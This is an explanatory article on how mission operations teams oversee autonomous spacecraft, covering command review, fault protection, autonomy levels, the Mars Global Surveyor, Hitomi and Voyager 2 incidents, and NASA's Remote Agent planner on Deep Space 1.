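# Human oversight of autonomous spacecraft by mission operations teams

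## How spacecraft are commanded, and why the ground cannot always step in

Mission operations is the work of running a spacecraft after launch. A team on Earth plans what the spacecraft will do, sends it commands, monitors its condition and deals with faults. The Indian standards bureau's edition of the international standard ISO 14950 (BIS, 2024) lists the purposes of this work: to keep the mission's data or services available, do routine housekeeping, recover from problems on board, and manage onboard resources so that the mission yields as much as possible over its lifetime.

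Most uncrewed spacecraft also do some things on their own. *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) gives the early, simple example of a spacecraft that turns towards the Sun when its power runs low. Newer software can plan observations, steer a rover around rocks or move a satellite out of another's path. People on the ground still decide much of what this software may do. How well they can oversee it depends on how commands reach the spacecraft and how long each step takes.

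### One command, from request to result

When a scientist wants an orbiter at Mars to photograph a crater, the request goes first to planners, who weigh it against other requests for the same power, memory and pointing time. NASA's *Onboard Systems*, a chapter of the agency's introduction to space flight, describes this stage as a negotiation between the planning and sequencing teams, the spacecraft engineers and the scientists. The result is a command sequence, a list of commands that the ground team prepares and the spacecraft executes later, usually at set times. The sequence for the crater photograph includes commands to turn the spacecraft, switch on the camera, take the exposure, store the image and turn the spacecraft back.

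Reviewers then check the sequence against the flight rules, which are written restrictions on how the team may operate the spacecraft. A rule might forbid pointing the camera within a certain angle of the Sun, because sunlight would ruin the detector. The team may also test the sequence on the ground, using a software or hardware copy of the spacecraft, to look for problems such as a battery that drains too far or a turn that takes longer than planned. A responsible manager then approves the sequence for uplink (transmission to the spacecraft), and a ground station sends it.

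The onboard computer checks each command it receives. ECSS, the body through which the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry write common standards, sets requirements for commands in *Space segment operability* (2025). The standard requires the spacecraft to reject an invalid command on arrival. For functions that could permanently damage the mission if they ran at the wrong moment, such as firing an explosive release device, it requires at least two separate commands, one to arm and one to execute. When operators load a mission-critical value into a register, the value must take effect only after a separate execute command, so that they can read it back first. No command may permanently end the spacecraft's ability to receive commands.

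The instructions for the photograph now stay in memory until the spacecraft's clock reaches the right count. NASA reproduces a few lines from a sequence for Cassini, which flew past Jupiter in 2000 on its way to Saturn. In those lines, two instruments start within the same second, each at its own clock count.

While the sequence runs, the spacecraft collects telemetry, measurements of its own state such as voltages, temperatures and switch positions. It returns these with the image by downlink. ECSS requires enough telemetry for the ground to verify that the spacecraft accepted, routed and executed each command. Every command must also be labelled with its source, so that engineers can tell their own commands from those issued by an onboard process. The operators compare the telemetry with what they expected, investigate any difference and use the result in the next plan.

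The cycle may take weeks for an orbiter's long sequence, or a working day for the Perseverance rover on Mars. Either way, nearly all the human judgement comes before the uplink. Once on board, the commands run at their scheduled times, whether or not anyone on Earth can watch.

### Signal delay, contacts and the response-time condition

A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits. A signal from a satellite a few hundred kilometres up takes a few thousandths of a second. To exchange signals with a spacecraft, operators must also wait for a contact, the period when a ground station has it in view and is free to serve it. A satellite in low orbit stays in view of a station for roughly ten minutes per pass. Deep-space missions share a small number of large antennas, and NASA notes that constant tracking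 is rare. A spacecraft may also have its own antenna turned away from Earth while it gathers data. Around solar conjunction, when the Sun is between Earth and the spacecraft, communication can fail for days at a time.

Whether the ground can prevent a particular harm is then a matter of addition. NASA (2012), in a draft handbook on fault management, uses the term "time to criticality" for the time that a failure's effects need to reach the point where they irrevocably compromise an objective. Any response has to be faster than that. For a response from the ground, the condition is:

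*wait for a contact + downlink time + diagnosis and review + wait for an uplink opportunity + uplink time < time until the harm*

NASA's breakdown also includes the time before a fault has any observable effect and the time the spacecraft needs to carry out the correction. Both make the condition harder to meet.

Suppose a solar panel sticks at the wrong angle on both a Mars orbiter and a satellite in low Earth orbit, and each spacecraft's battery will be beyond recovery in 12 hours. Suppose also that each team needs four hours to understand the fault and review a fix.

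| Step (all figures invented) | Mars orbiter | Satellite in low Earth orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a contact | 5 h | 50 min |
| Downlink | 20 min | 2 min |
| Diagnosis and review | 4 h | 4 h |
| Wait for an uplink opportunity | 3 h | 49 min |
| Uplink | 20 min | 1 min |
| Total | 12 h 40 min | 5 h 42 min |
| Time until the harm | 12 h | 12 h |

The satellite's team has more than six hours to spare, while the Mars team's fix arrives 40 minutes too late. Signal delay is not the main reason. If the signal takes 15 minutes to travel each way, instantaneous radio would save half an hour and the fix would still arrive ten minutes late, whereas cutting an hour from the diagnosis would get it there in time.

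Suppose the satellite's battery will last only two hours. A four-hour diagnosis would take too long, but a team that had written and approved the fix beforehand could recognise the fault in five minutes and send the command during the same ten-minute pass, 58 minutes after the fault began. Preparation removes most of the diagnosis and all of the second wait. If the damage took ten minutes, even this team could prevent it only when the fault occurred during a pass or just before one.

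ECSS requires each mission to set a minimum response time for the ground, in hours, with one value for critical phases and another for the rest, and rules out any design that needs people to react faster. The spacecraft must also be able to continue normal operations without contact for a set number of days. For deep-space missions, this is typically ten days plus the length of the longest conjunction.

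### Fault protection and safe mode

Anything the ground is too slow to do has to happen on board. Fault protection is onboard software that detects faults and responds without waiting for the ground. In *Fault Management Metrics*, Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues treat each such function as a control loop that detects a failure, diagnoses it, selects a response and carries it out. The loop must complete all four steps before the failure causes the harm it is meant to prevent. Each step also depends on the success of the one before, so the probabilities multiply. If each step works 95% of the time, the whole loop works about 81% of the time.

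Diagnosis is often the hard part. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a satellite turns more slowly than it should. A thruster valve may have stuck closed, debris may be blocking a propellant line, or a valve further up may have lost power. One check on the rate of rotation detects all of these faults, and switching to another set of thrusters may deal with them without anyone knowing the cause. But when the right response depends on the cause, the software may choose the wrong one. If the fault is equally likely to be in any of three locations and the software may try only one, it will be right a third of the time.

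Safe mode is the usual solution when the ground cannot respond in time. The spacecraft stops its normal work, shuts down or reconfigures equipment to prevent damage, and waits for the ground. Some missions use other names, such as contingency mode or safe hold. Under the ECSS definition, a safe mode must keep the spacecraft safe for significantly longer than the ground's reaction time, with communications available throughout so that operators can carry out the recovery. For deep-space missions, ECSS recommends a minimum of ten days plus the longest conjunction. Safe mode does not repair the fault, but it helps meet the response-time condition by extending the time until harm from hours to weeks, which gives the ground time for slow, careful diagnosis.

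Missions also prepare for communication failures. Spacecraft commonly have a command-loss timer, which restarts every time a command arrives from Earth. If the timer reaches zero, after perhaps a week, the software begins switching to spare receiving equipment, on the assumption that something in the current equipment has broken. The most basic protective instructions are usually stored in permanent memory, where a malfunctioning program cannot overwrite them. On Magellan, which mapped Venus by radar, these instructions filled one kilobyte.

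Waiting is not always safe, however. NASA (2012) contrasts a survey mission, which can stop for days and resume, with a comet flyby, which collects all its data in one short encounter. A flyby spacecraft that enters safe mode at the wrong moment survives but fails its mission. Engineers call a spacecraft that stops and waits for help fail-safe, and one that must restore its own functions and carry on fail-operational.

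Fault protection can also respond to false alarms. Johnson and colleagues point out that setting a threshold close to normal behaviour detects more real failures but also triggers more needless responses, each of which can lose data or use up a spare. ECSS therefore forbids fault protection from acting on a single reading of a monitored value. Even in a well-tuned system, some faults with catastrophic effects will escape detection or isolation in time, as NASA acknowledges in its software engineering handbook.

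### How operators make up for what the software cannot do

An operations accommodation is a procedure, limit, review, tool or staffing arrangement on the ground that compensates for something the onboard system cannot be trusted to do alone. The term does not come from any official standard. Six kinds recur across missions, and they differ mainly in when people exercise judgement.

The most familiar form of oversight is review before sending, in which people check the actual commands while they can still change them. This works for a fixed sequence. When the software will make its own choices, reviewers cannot see the final commands, so operators also limit what it may choose. For example, they might let an onboard planner move an observation within a two-hour window but give it no access to the thrusters. Operators can go further by setting abort criteria, which specify in advance the measurements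 that should end an activity, so that the spacecraft can end it when the team cannot step in.

With staged release, operators give a new function a little authority, study how it behaves, and then give it more. They may begin by letting it make recommendations that it cannot act on. Fallback to manual control lets operators return to the older way of working if the new function performs poorly. Both practices need suitable hardware and software on the spacecraft. ECSS requires that the ground be able to switch each autonomous function on and off individually, and that in normal modes a function the ground has switched off stay off until the ground restores it.

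In the last kind, supervision by exception, software monitors the routine telemetry and alerts a person only when something looks wrong. This becomes attractive when there are more spacecraft or decisions than people can review. It saves labour but makes operators dependent on the software, since they will probably never look at a failure it does not flag.

Accommodations can be a sound choice, but they can also just defer costs until after launch. NASA (2012) warns of projects passing functions "over-the-fence" to operations because they arrive too late or cost too much for the spacecraft's builders, without properly studying the effect on lifetime cost or mission risk. The design looks cheaper before launch, but operators then have to use complicated, fragile procedures for the rest of the mission.

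### Who approves, who watches: the autonomy scales

With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before the system takes it. If the person does not respond, the system does nothing, which is safe as long as waiting does no harm. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and may intervene, so the action goes ahead unless the person stops it. The person can do so only if they learn of the action and get a command to the spacecraft in time. An operator who learns of a manoeuvre at Mars from telemetry 15 minutes old is too late to change it, but can still change the next one.

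ECSS distinguishes four levels of spacecraft autonomy in normal operations, E1 to E4. Baker, an engineer at the defence company BlueHalo, and Phillips, of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, propose six levels, modelled on those for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the spacecraft does | What it leaves to the ground |
|---|---|---|
| ECSS E1 | Little beyond safety functions | Real-time control of normal operations |
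| ECSS E2 | Executes a stored schedule | Writing the commands and their timing |
| ECSS E3 | Responds to events and runs stored procedures | Writing the procedures and choosing the triggers |
| ECSS E4 | Replans to meet goals | Setting the goals |
| Baker and Phillips 0 | Enters safe mode after an anomaly | All analysis and every other action |
| Baker and Phillips 1 | Reports its own view of its situation | Checking that view; all commands |
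| Baker and Phillips 2 | Forecasts risks and proposes remedies | Approving and starting the remedies |
| Baker and Phillips 3 | Acts on faults and risks; proposes mission plans | Approving the mission plans |
| Baker and Phillips 4 | Makes and executes mission plans, then reports | Regular monitoring; a share in setting mission parameters |
| Baker and Phillips 5 | Sets its own mission parameters and plans | Occasional monitoring |

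Under ECSS, the ground controls normal operations in real time at E1 and defines them in advance at E2. For E3 and E4, ECSS describes only what happens on board, so the ground's role has to be inferred from what the spacecraft does not do. ECSS grades the form in which instructions reach the spacecraft, from direct commands to goals, while Baker and Phillips grade authority. The photograph of the crater, taken from a stored sequence, is E2. At Baker and Phillips' Level 3, people are on the loop for faults and in the loop for mission plans, and at Level 4 the plans no longer need their approval. An E4 spacecraft could belong to either level, depending on whether it must ask before it acts on a new plan. Even at E4, ECSS requires an off switch for every autonomous function, which Baker and Phillips' levels do not include.

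A companion paper, *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025), applies the same six levels to groups of satellites and adds separate scales for the ground segment and for the users of space systems, such as a military commander. Baker and Phillips acknowledge that the levels, which are meant for explaining spacecraft to lawmakers and the public, contain loosely defined terms and offer little help to anyone designing an autonomous system.

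Their ground scale is still useful for thinking about oversight because it is based on whether a person or a program on the ground reads the telemetry and chooses the commands. A satellite at Level 0, with no autonomy beyond entering safe mode, could receive all its commands from ground software at Level 4, while people read the reports afterwards. The satellite's level alone therefore doesn't show whether a person approved anything it did.

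## Mars Global Surveyor, Hitomi and Voyager 2: when the ground sends the wrong values

Commands approved by people can still be wrong. NASA lost Mars Global Surveyor in 2006, and Japan lost the X-ray telescope Hitomi in 2016, after operators sent each spacecraft wrong values. In 2023 a wrong command cut off contact with Voyager 2, 19.9 billion kilometres away, but the team restored contact within two weeks.

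In the losses of Mars Global Surveyor and Hitomi, the harmful values were in the spacecraft's memory for weeks or months before they had any effect. This kind of error is called latent because it does no harm until a later condition makes the software use the wrong value. The Voyager 2 command took effect at once, and the spacecraft already had a routine on board that could undo it.

### Mars Global Surveyor

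Mars Global Surveyor launched in 1996 to study Mars from orbit and had just begun its fourth mission extension when NASA lost contact with it. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007) describes how an internal review board traced the loss back to a discrepancy that was itself too small to matter.

The spacecraft had two redundant control systems, each with its own copy of the settings. One setting gave the direction of the main antenna in contingency mode, this mission's name for safe mode, and needed occasional updates. In September 2005 operators updated the two copies at different times and entered the number with slightly different precision. The difference had no practical effect, but when a later readout of the whole memory showed that the copies did not match, the team decided to correct them.

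In June 2006 the team sent the correction as a direct memory command, which writes data to specified addresses in the onboard computer. The addresses were wrong, so the upload disabled the limits on how far the solar panels could turn and corrupted the antenna direction for contingency mode, which the team was trying to correct. The mission continued for five more months.

On 2 November the team sent a routine command to turn the solar panels away from the Sun, to control their temperature. With the limits gone, one panel drove against its mechanical stop. The fault-protection software classified this as a jammed joint and put the spacecraft into contingency mode, in an orientation that exposed one of the two batteries to direct sunlight. The battery overheated. The power software treated the high temperature as a sign of overcharging and cut the battery's charging short on every orbit. The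 other battery kept charging but could not carry the whole load. Both were probably empty within 12 hours. The spacecraft was correctly oriented for communication, but the second corrupted setting had left its antenna pointing away from Earth.

Controllers saw only the start of the failure. During a 13-minute contact on 2 November, telemetry showed a string of alarms, a stuck panel drive and an automatic switch to the backup drive controller. The panel turned freely on the backup, and there was no sign of immediate danger. The operations team, at Lockheed Martin in Denver, called in the engineers straight away. At the next contact, about two hours later, the main receivers picked up nothing, and every attempt to command the spacecraft failed.

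The wrong antenna setting had removed the downlink, so the ground lacked the data to diagnose the problem, although the contact schedule allowed time to respond. Contacts could come two hours apart, and the batteries lasted ten to twelve hours. Some hours after the alarms, separate radio science equipment running on a preset schedule recorded signals from the spacecraft that were too weak for the main receivers. The team learned of the recording only during the following week, when the batteries were almost certainly flat.

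No telemetry from those last hours exists, so the account of them is a reconstruction. A Lockheed Martin engineer identified the June upload as the likely cause, and the board accepted that. The board found that the team had followed procedures, but that the procedures were inadequate to catch the errors. It also criticised the design of the spacecraft because its fault protection had selected a thermally unsafe orientation and its telemetry gave the ground too little information about the first fault.

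NASA had reduced the mission's budget and staff during its extensions, as is usual for long missions. The board found "no direct evidence that these reductions caused this anomaly", but judged that such cuts can increase risk. It added that nobody had assessed the risks of normal staff turnover and that the team should have reviewed the control settings periodically. It also found that training was excellent for some positions but uneven overall. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2007), a summary for other missions, lists ten recommendations from the board, including that cost savings late in a mission should not create excessive risks.

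A ground mistake had already affected the same spacecraft before any extension. According to NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1998), staff installed a new version of the ground software a day early in 1997, without adequately reviewing what the change of date would affect. The new version was incompatible with the onboard software, and the spacecraft repeated an engine burn it had just completed. Such errors happen even without cuts, though cuts may make them more likely.

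### Hitomi: a rotation that did not exist

JAXA, the Japanese space agency, launched Hitomi on 17 February 2016 for a planned three years of X-ray astronomy. The satellite broke up 38 days later. Japan had spent 31 billion yen, about $280 million, on the project, according to Spaceflight Now's *Attitude control failures led to break-up of Japanese astronomy satellite*. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) describes two separate errors that combined on 26 March: a false estimate of the satellite's rotation and wrong thruster values that operators had uploaded four weeks earlier.

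Hitomi worked out where it was pointing using gyroscopes, which measured how fast it was turning, and a star tracker, a camera that measured its direction by recognising stars. Gyroscope readings contain a small error, which accumulates as the software adds them up. An error of 0.01 degrees a second puts the calculated direction off by 0.1 degrees after ten seconds. The software therefore estimated the error by comparing the gyroscopes with the star tracker, and corrected for it.

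After a large turn, the software restarted this estimate with a setting that made it react strongly to new data. The estimate would jump to a high value, then settle quickly with more star tracker readings, and the quick settling left more time for observing. On 26 March the tracker began supplying data at about 04:10 Japanese time and the estimate jumped as usual. Then the tracker lost track of its stars, and the estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees an hour.

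When the tracker recovered about four minutes later, its measured direction differed by more than one degree from the direction the software had calculated. An error of 21.7 degrees an hour produces a one-degree gap in less than three minutes. The designers had decided that a gap this large meant the tracker was faulty, so the software ignored it from then on.

Hitomi's software wrongly calculated that the satellite was rotating. To stop this rotation, the software used the reaction wheels, heavy wheels that turn the satellite when they change speed. This made Hitomi actually rotate, at about 22 degrees an hour, and its solar panels slowly turned away from the Sun.

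An onboard Sun sensor could have revealed this, but the fault-detection software did not use it. The sensor was accurate over only 20 degrees, whereas the satellite could tilt up to 30 degrees from the Sun in normal operation, and the project did not want to lose observing time to needless safe holds. The designers considered but did not adopt two other automatic checks, one triggered when star tracker updates stopped and one when the Sun moved more than 41 degrees off. Instead, Hitomi would report a running count of missed updates, and operators would deal with any problem. JAXA found that the project had not adequately told operators what to do, and they took no special action.

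The reaction wheels went on absorbing momentum because the magnetic devices that normally remove it also relied on the false attitude. At a limit of 120 newton-metre-seconds, the software was set to treat the wheels as failed and switch to a safe hold that used thrusters. JAXA estimates that this switch happened between 10:06 and 10:10. The thrusters should have turned the panels back to the Sun, but they spun the satellite faster and faster until both panels broke off, probably along with the long boom that carried some of the instruments. JAXA calculated that the panel mountings fail at a spin rate of about 150 degrees a second.

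### Six minus signs

Extending the boom, which had been folded for launch, changed the satellite's mass distribution, so operators had to update several control settings. On 25 February JAXA and its support contractor decided to adjust the thruster settings too, to match the thrusters' measured performance. The pre-launch plans did not include this change, and the two organisations never shared the details of which values would change and how.

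One of the contractor's operators used a software tool to generate a table of 24 coefficients, six of them negative. The operator then entered them by hand into a second tool, which needed those six as positive numbers. The operator had used both tools before but had never done this job, and did not know that the negative values had to be converted. The tools had no manual because they were meant for the developers who had built the system.

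In JAXA's simplified example, the software tries to turn the satellite in the negative direction about one axis, with a strength of 100. With the correct coefficients, the firing times for the four thrusters are 0, 100, 0 and 100. With the signs wrong, they are 0, −100, 0 and −100. To save fuel, the software then subtracts the smallest of the four numbers from each, which gives 100, 0, 100 and 0, the firing pattern for a turn in the positive direction. The same thing happened on the other two axes, so the thrusters pushed the satellite in the same direction whichever way the software tried to turn it.

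The operator orally asked a colleague to run the simulator but did not make clear that the thruster values had changed and needed testing. Nobody ran them through the simulator or checked for a result. JAXA ordered the upload without confirming that the preparations were complete, and neither organisation had set a point where work had to stop until someone had seen the test results. The upload took place on 28 February. The team had rehearsed launch day, the first day of the critical phase and normal operations, but had never rehearsed a change of settings.

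During the investigation, JAXA ran the same values in a simulation, and the simulated satellite spun fast enough to break apart. The missing test would very likely have exposed the error if it had included a thruster safe hold. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA-JAXA Science Cooperation Remains Solid Despite Hitomi Setback* reports that Saku Tsuneta, who headed JAXA's space science institute, said the individual who made the mistake should not be blamed, because the system should not have let a single human error cause a catastrophe.

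### Could the ground have saved Hitomi?

For Hitomi, the record supplies most of the times needed to apply the response-time condition.

| Japanese time, 26 March | Event | Time to estimated break-up |
|---|---|---|
| 03:02–03:13 | Contact through Uchinoura, Japan; all normal | 7 h 35 min |
| About 04:10 | False rotation estimate; satellite starts to turn | 6 h 27 min |
| 05:49–06:02 | Contact through Maspalomas, Spain; low power, wrong attitude | 4 h 48 min |
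| 07:31–07:44 | Second contact through Maspalomas; attitude still wrong | 3 h 6 min |
| 09:52–10:04 | Contact through Mingenew, Australia; low power in daylight, wheels at 112 of 120 | 45 min |
| 10:06–10:10 | Switch to thruster safe hold (estimated) | About 30 min |
| 10:37 | Break-up (estimated) | – |
| 16:40 | Operators at Uchinoura find no signal | – |

The practical deadline was the switch to thrusters at about 10:06. Someone reading the telemetry at 05:49 would have had more than four hours and two further contacts in which to send a command. A team with a prepared response could have used the 07:31 contact, and a team that needed four hours for diagnosis might still have made the last one with minutes to spare.

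Since 17 March JAXA had used the overseas stations only for ranging, which measures Hitomi's distance, and had stopped monitoring telemetry during those contacts. It is less certain whether the overseas stations could have sent a command that morning. In the first days after launch JAXA had commanded and monitored Hitomi around the clock through as many contacts as it could get, which suggests that JAXA could have made the stations ready.

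The outcome would have depended heavily on which command controllers sent. A cautious controller who sees an unexplained fault might well order a safe hold, but a thruster safe hold would have destroyed the satellite sooner. Hitomi also had a safe hold that used only the reaction wheels. JAXA notes that an early switch to it would have moved control to the backup computer, cleared the false estimate and let the magnetic devices reduce the momentum stored in the wheels. By 09:52 the wheels were so near their limit that even this might have ended in thruster control. Controllers therefore had their best chance at 07:31, with a response worked out in advance. Even then, the wrong thruster values would have stayed on board and remained a danger in a later emergency.

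A government subcommittee asked why the team had scheduled the turn for the end of a contact. JAXA replied in *第26回宇宙開発利用部会における指摘事項のうち小委員会にて検証を行う事項についての回答* (2016) that Uchinoura could reach Hitomi only five times a day, so routine observing would require turns that nobody could watch. The team had worked up to this gradually, starting with turns that finished within a contact, then letting some finish out of contact and checking them at the next one, and later having the manufacturer's experts on call. The turn on 26 March was the first followed by a long period out of contact and no monitoring of telemetry at the next opportunity.

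The stages of this release were sensible, but there were no written criteria for moving from one to the next. The star tracker had already malfunctioned 19 times since launch. The team had found only a partial workaround and planned to adjust the tracker's settings after 26 March. JAXA later concluded that the step was premature.

### Voyager 2

Voyager 2 left Earth in 1977 and is now in interstellar space. On 21 July 2023 its operators sent a series of commands that turned its antenna 2 degrees away from Earth, according to NASA JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023). Hackaday's *Voyager Command Glitch Causes Unplanned Pause In Communications* (2023) gives the width of the antenna's beam as about 2.3 degrees in one radio band and 0.5 degrees in the other, so Earth was outside the beam in both bands. The probe could neither receive commands in the normal way nor return data.

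Suzanne Dodd, the project manager, explained the mistake to Cosmos magazine. Her team had built a command to adjust the antenna's pointing slightly. On review, they noticed a wrong parameter and built a corrected version, but then accidentally sent the earlier one.

Voyager 2 resets its orientation several times a year to keep its antenna pointed at Earth, using the Sun and the bright star Canopus as references. The next reset was due on 15 October, 86 days after the error. Dodd was confident it would restore contact, but she did not want to rely on it or wait three months for the science data.

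On 1 August NASA JPL announced that several antennas together had detected the probe's carrier signal, which was too faint to yield data but showed that the probe was still working. The Canberra tracking station, the only one that can reach Voyager 2, then sent a command to turn the probe's antenna back towards Earth. Cosmos reports that the transmission was about 250 per cent stronger than normal, to improve the chances of the misaligned antenna picking it up. The command took 18.5 hours to arrive, and the team waited another 18.5 hours to learn whether it had worked. Data began arriving again on 4 August. If the attempt had failed, the team could still have waited for the October reset.

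### Review can introduce errors too

NASA JPL reported that the Mars Global Surveyor board was recommending more thorough reviews of all non-routine changes to stored data. For two of these spacecraft, though, the trouble followed from a check that had worked. The memory readout correctly showed that Mars Global Surveyor's two antenna settings differed. If nobody had looked, the orbiter would have kept running with a harmless mismatch. Voyager 2's reviewers correctly found a bad parameter, but after the command was rebuilt, someone had to choose between the new version and the faulty one.

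A correction is a new change that often comes outside the normal routine. It may get less scrutiny than the original because the team thinks of the problem as solved. Teams can reduce this risk by asking whether a discrepancy needs correcting at all, and by reviewing the correction as strictly as any other command.

Hitomi's thruster error and Mars Global Surveyor's repeated burn in 1997 fit this argument less well, because missed checks let both through. Errors that reviewers catch also rarely lead to a public investigation, so the public record leaves out most of review's successes. Three incidents cannot show whether review causes more trouble than it prevents, and it would be surprising if it did. They do show that a review is incomplete until someone has verified what the team actually sends.

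A team that finds a problem must still decide what to do about it. The Mars Global Surveyor team changed a setting that was harmless. During Hitomi's development, reviewers noticed that the estimate of gyroscope error rose to high values after a restart. In later discussions, they concluded that the setting, which was in fact dangerous, needed no adjustment, although not every committee member agreed.

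### Settings that only an emergency uses

Operators quickly notice a wrong value that the spacecraft uses every day. A bad camera setting, for example, spoils the next picture. Mars Global Surveyor's contingency antenna direction and Hitomi's thruster coefficients were not used daily, so the errors in them went unnoticed until each spacecraft was already in trouble. The wrong values then disabled the protections that relied on them.

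Errors can also stay hidden in settings that apply outside safe mode, such as limits that a spacecraft rarely reaches. Mars Global Surveyor's solar panel limits applied in normal operations, yet their loss went unnoticed for almost five months, presumably because no command had tried to move a panel past them. The delay also makes diagnosis harder. When the alarms arrived on 2 November, operators had little reason to connect them with a memory upload in June.

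Operators could test the emergency settings in flight. For Hitomi, a test of thruster safe hold would have started the spin that destroyed it, although operators watching in real time might have stopped the spin. A ground simulation avoids that danger, but it can catch wrong values only if it uses the same values as the spacecraft and actually enters safe mode.

### Which checks would have caught the errors

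| Error | A check that would have caught it | A check that could have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Mars Global Surveyor: wrong memory addresses | Compare the whole memory after the upload with a prediction of what it should contain | Read back only the addresses in the command, which would hold exactly the data sent |
| Hitomi: negative coefficients | Simulate a thruster safe hold with turns in both directions, or make the tool reject negative entries | Compare the values on board with the file sent, since both contained the same error |
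| Hitomi: false rotation estimate | Read power and attitude at 05:49, or let the Sun sensor trigger a wheel-based safe hold | Compare the gyroscopes with the calculated attitude, which was based on them |
| Voyager 2: superseded command | Compare the file awaiting transmission with the approved version | Review the rebuilt command again, since it was correct |

Under an ECSS rule, operators must be able to read back a critical value before it takes effect. This is useful for confirming that the spacecraft received what the ground sent, but it cannot show that the ground sent the right value. To check that, operators need to compare the value with an independent source, such as a separate calculation or a simulation of how the spacecraft will behave.

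The teams might have caught all three bad uploads by running the exact files on an accurate copy of each spacecraft before transmission, then forcing the copy into safe mode to see whether it recovered. For Mars Global Surveyor, the copy would have needed the same memory layout, and the test would have had to drive the solar panels to their limits. Such a test takes time and skilled people, and few teams would run it to fix a rounding difference in a single number. After Hitomi, JAXA adopted a less demanding rule. Operators who change attitude-control settings in orbit should normally use values that the project verified before launch, and must test any others in a simulator or something comparable before sending them.

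### The case for onboard protection against ground mistakes

These incidents suggest that fault protection, which designers usually think of as a defence against broken equipment, should also protect the spacecraft from operators' mistakes. Better checks on the ground will reduce the number of wrong commands, but some will still get through, and the spacecraft may be out of contact when they take effect.

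Onboard protection software contributed to the loss of both Mars Global Surveyor and Hitomi. On Mars Global Surveyor, it diagnosed a jammed joint when a solar panel had reached its stop, and an overcharged battery when the battery had overheated. On Hitomi, it rejected a working star tracker and then fired the thrusters that broke up the satellite. More software of the same kind would have created more opportunities for a wrong diagnosis and more settings for operators to get wrong.

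Voyager 2's reset avoids much of this. It runs on a schedule, so it does not depend on detecting or diagnosing a fault. It takes its direction from the Sun and a star, so a mistaken pointing command does not affect its references. Mars Global Surveyor's contingency mode, by contrast, took its antenna direction from data that the ground had corrupted five months earlier, and Hitomi's safe hold took its thruster coefficients from the February upload. A faulty upload to the reset routine itself could have disabled Voyager 2's protection too, so routines of this kind need a stored copy that ordinary commands cannot alter.

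Voyager 2 could also coast safely for 86 days without contact, whereas Hitomi had about six hours between the false estimate and the thruster firings. Hitomi needed a protection that acted within hours, rather than a reset every few months, and that used evidence independent of the calculated attitude. Its Sun sensor could have supplied some of that evidence. Such a protection would have caused some needless safe holds and lost observing time, which the project had chosen to avoid.

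JAXA afterwards told its other projects to detect a wrong attitude from real measurements, such as Sun sensor output or solar panel power, whenever star tracker data were unavailable. The team building its Super Low Altitude Test Satellite began writing software to find the Sun from the power the satellite's panels produced.

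## Remote Agent and Earth Observing-1: the first AI planners given control

The operators of Mars Global Surveyor and Hitomi could have checked the exact values they sent, but when software on the spacecraft writes the commands, reviewers have no finished list to check before the uplink. NASA accepted this for a few days in May 1999, when it let an artificial intelligence system called Remote Agent run Deep Space 1, a probe built to test new technology. From 2003 it tried the same approach for much longer on Earth Observing-1 (EO-1), a satellite that photographed the Earth's surface.

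### From timed commands to goals

Remote Agent's operators sent it goals instead of a timed command sequence (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, *Remote Agent Experiment*, 2000). There were only two goals: to spend an hour a day working out the probe's orbit, and to run its ion engine for no more than 12 hours. Three onboard programs, developed by NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), worked out how to achieve them.

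The planner turned the goals into a schedule. Deep Space 1 found its position by photographing asteroids, so the planner got the choice of asteroids from the navigation software, scheduled the pictures, and added the turns needed to aim the camera. It also kept total power within what the solar panels could supply. Its model of the spacecraft included flight rules, such as keeping the camera on target during an exposure, so it applied them while building the schedule rather than using them to check a finished one.

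The executive broke each activity into commands and sent them to the ordinary flight software. It treated a goal as a state to maintain, so if the plan required a device to be on between two times and the device switched off, the executive turned it on again. Activities had flexible start and end times, so a short delay pushed back later activities without ruining the plan.

The third program, Livingstone, diagnosed faults by comparing sensor readings with models of how each component behaves when it works and when it fails. In one simulated fault, an error in the probe's orientation showed that one of two thruster valves had stuck closed. Livingstone could not determine which, but switching to another control mode would fix either fault. If no repair could save the plan, the executive put the spacecraft into a safe standby state and requested a new plan from the planner.

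### Handing over a little at a time

The developers built a 1995 prototype for complete autonomy, which would have required operators to hand over everything at once. Pell, Sawyer and colleagues describe in *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent* how working with Deep Space 1's ground operators changed the design. The new version could accept instructions at several levels of detail, although the experiment used only part of this design.

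| Level | What the ground sends | What the onboard software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | Goals | The plan, the commands and the response to faults |
| Partial autonomy | Goals, with some activities specified in detail | The rest of the plan, the commands and the response to faults |
| Ground-based planning | A complete plan | How to carry out each activity |
| Sequencer | Commands with set times | Nothing |
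| Real-time commanding | Commands to execute at once | Nothing |

Remote Agent was meant to "minimize the necessity, but maximize the capability, for human interaction". A mission could begin with timed commands and then move to plans made on the ground, which would test the executive while people could still check every plan. Only then would operators let the software make its own plans. They could return to a lower level of autonomy at any time, or vary the level by phase or activity. Pell and colleagues suggest leaving a ten-year cruise to Pluto to the software but giving people a major role in planning the one-day flyby. If Remote Agent could not find a plan, or its plans kept failing, it would stop planning and wait for help.

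Tighter control was not always safer. Real-time commands ran alongside everything else on the spacecraft, and no software checked them for conflicts. Operators also found it harder to foresee conflicts because timing was flexible, so even with a copy of the current plan they could not know exactly what the spacecraft was doing.

If operators change a setting to make the spacecraft turn more slowly, and the change arrives just before a planned turn, the turn may overrun and the plan may fail. Pell and colleagues solved this by sending such a change as a goal, so that the planner could choose a suitable time for it and allow for its effects.

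They used a similar approach for faults. Operators could mark a device as unusable, and the next plan would leave it out. If they wrongly marked a broken device as healthy, the software would try it, detect the failure and mark it as broken again. Pell and colleagues expected this to waste time but do no serious harm. Mars Global Surveyor and Hitomi had no comparable way to test the wrong values they received.

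### Limits and tests before the flight

Bernard and colleagues argued that Remote Agent was similar to fault protection, which also issues commands based on the spacecraft's current state. The flight team was still uneasy, especially about the planner. To build confidence, the developers ran an identical planner on the ground and listed the commands they expected Remote Agent to issue.

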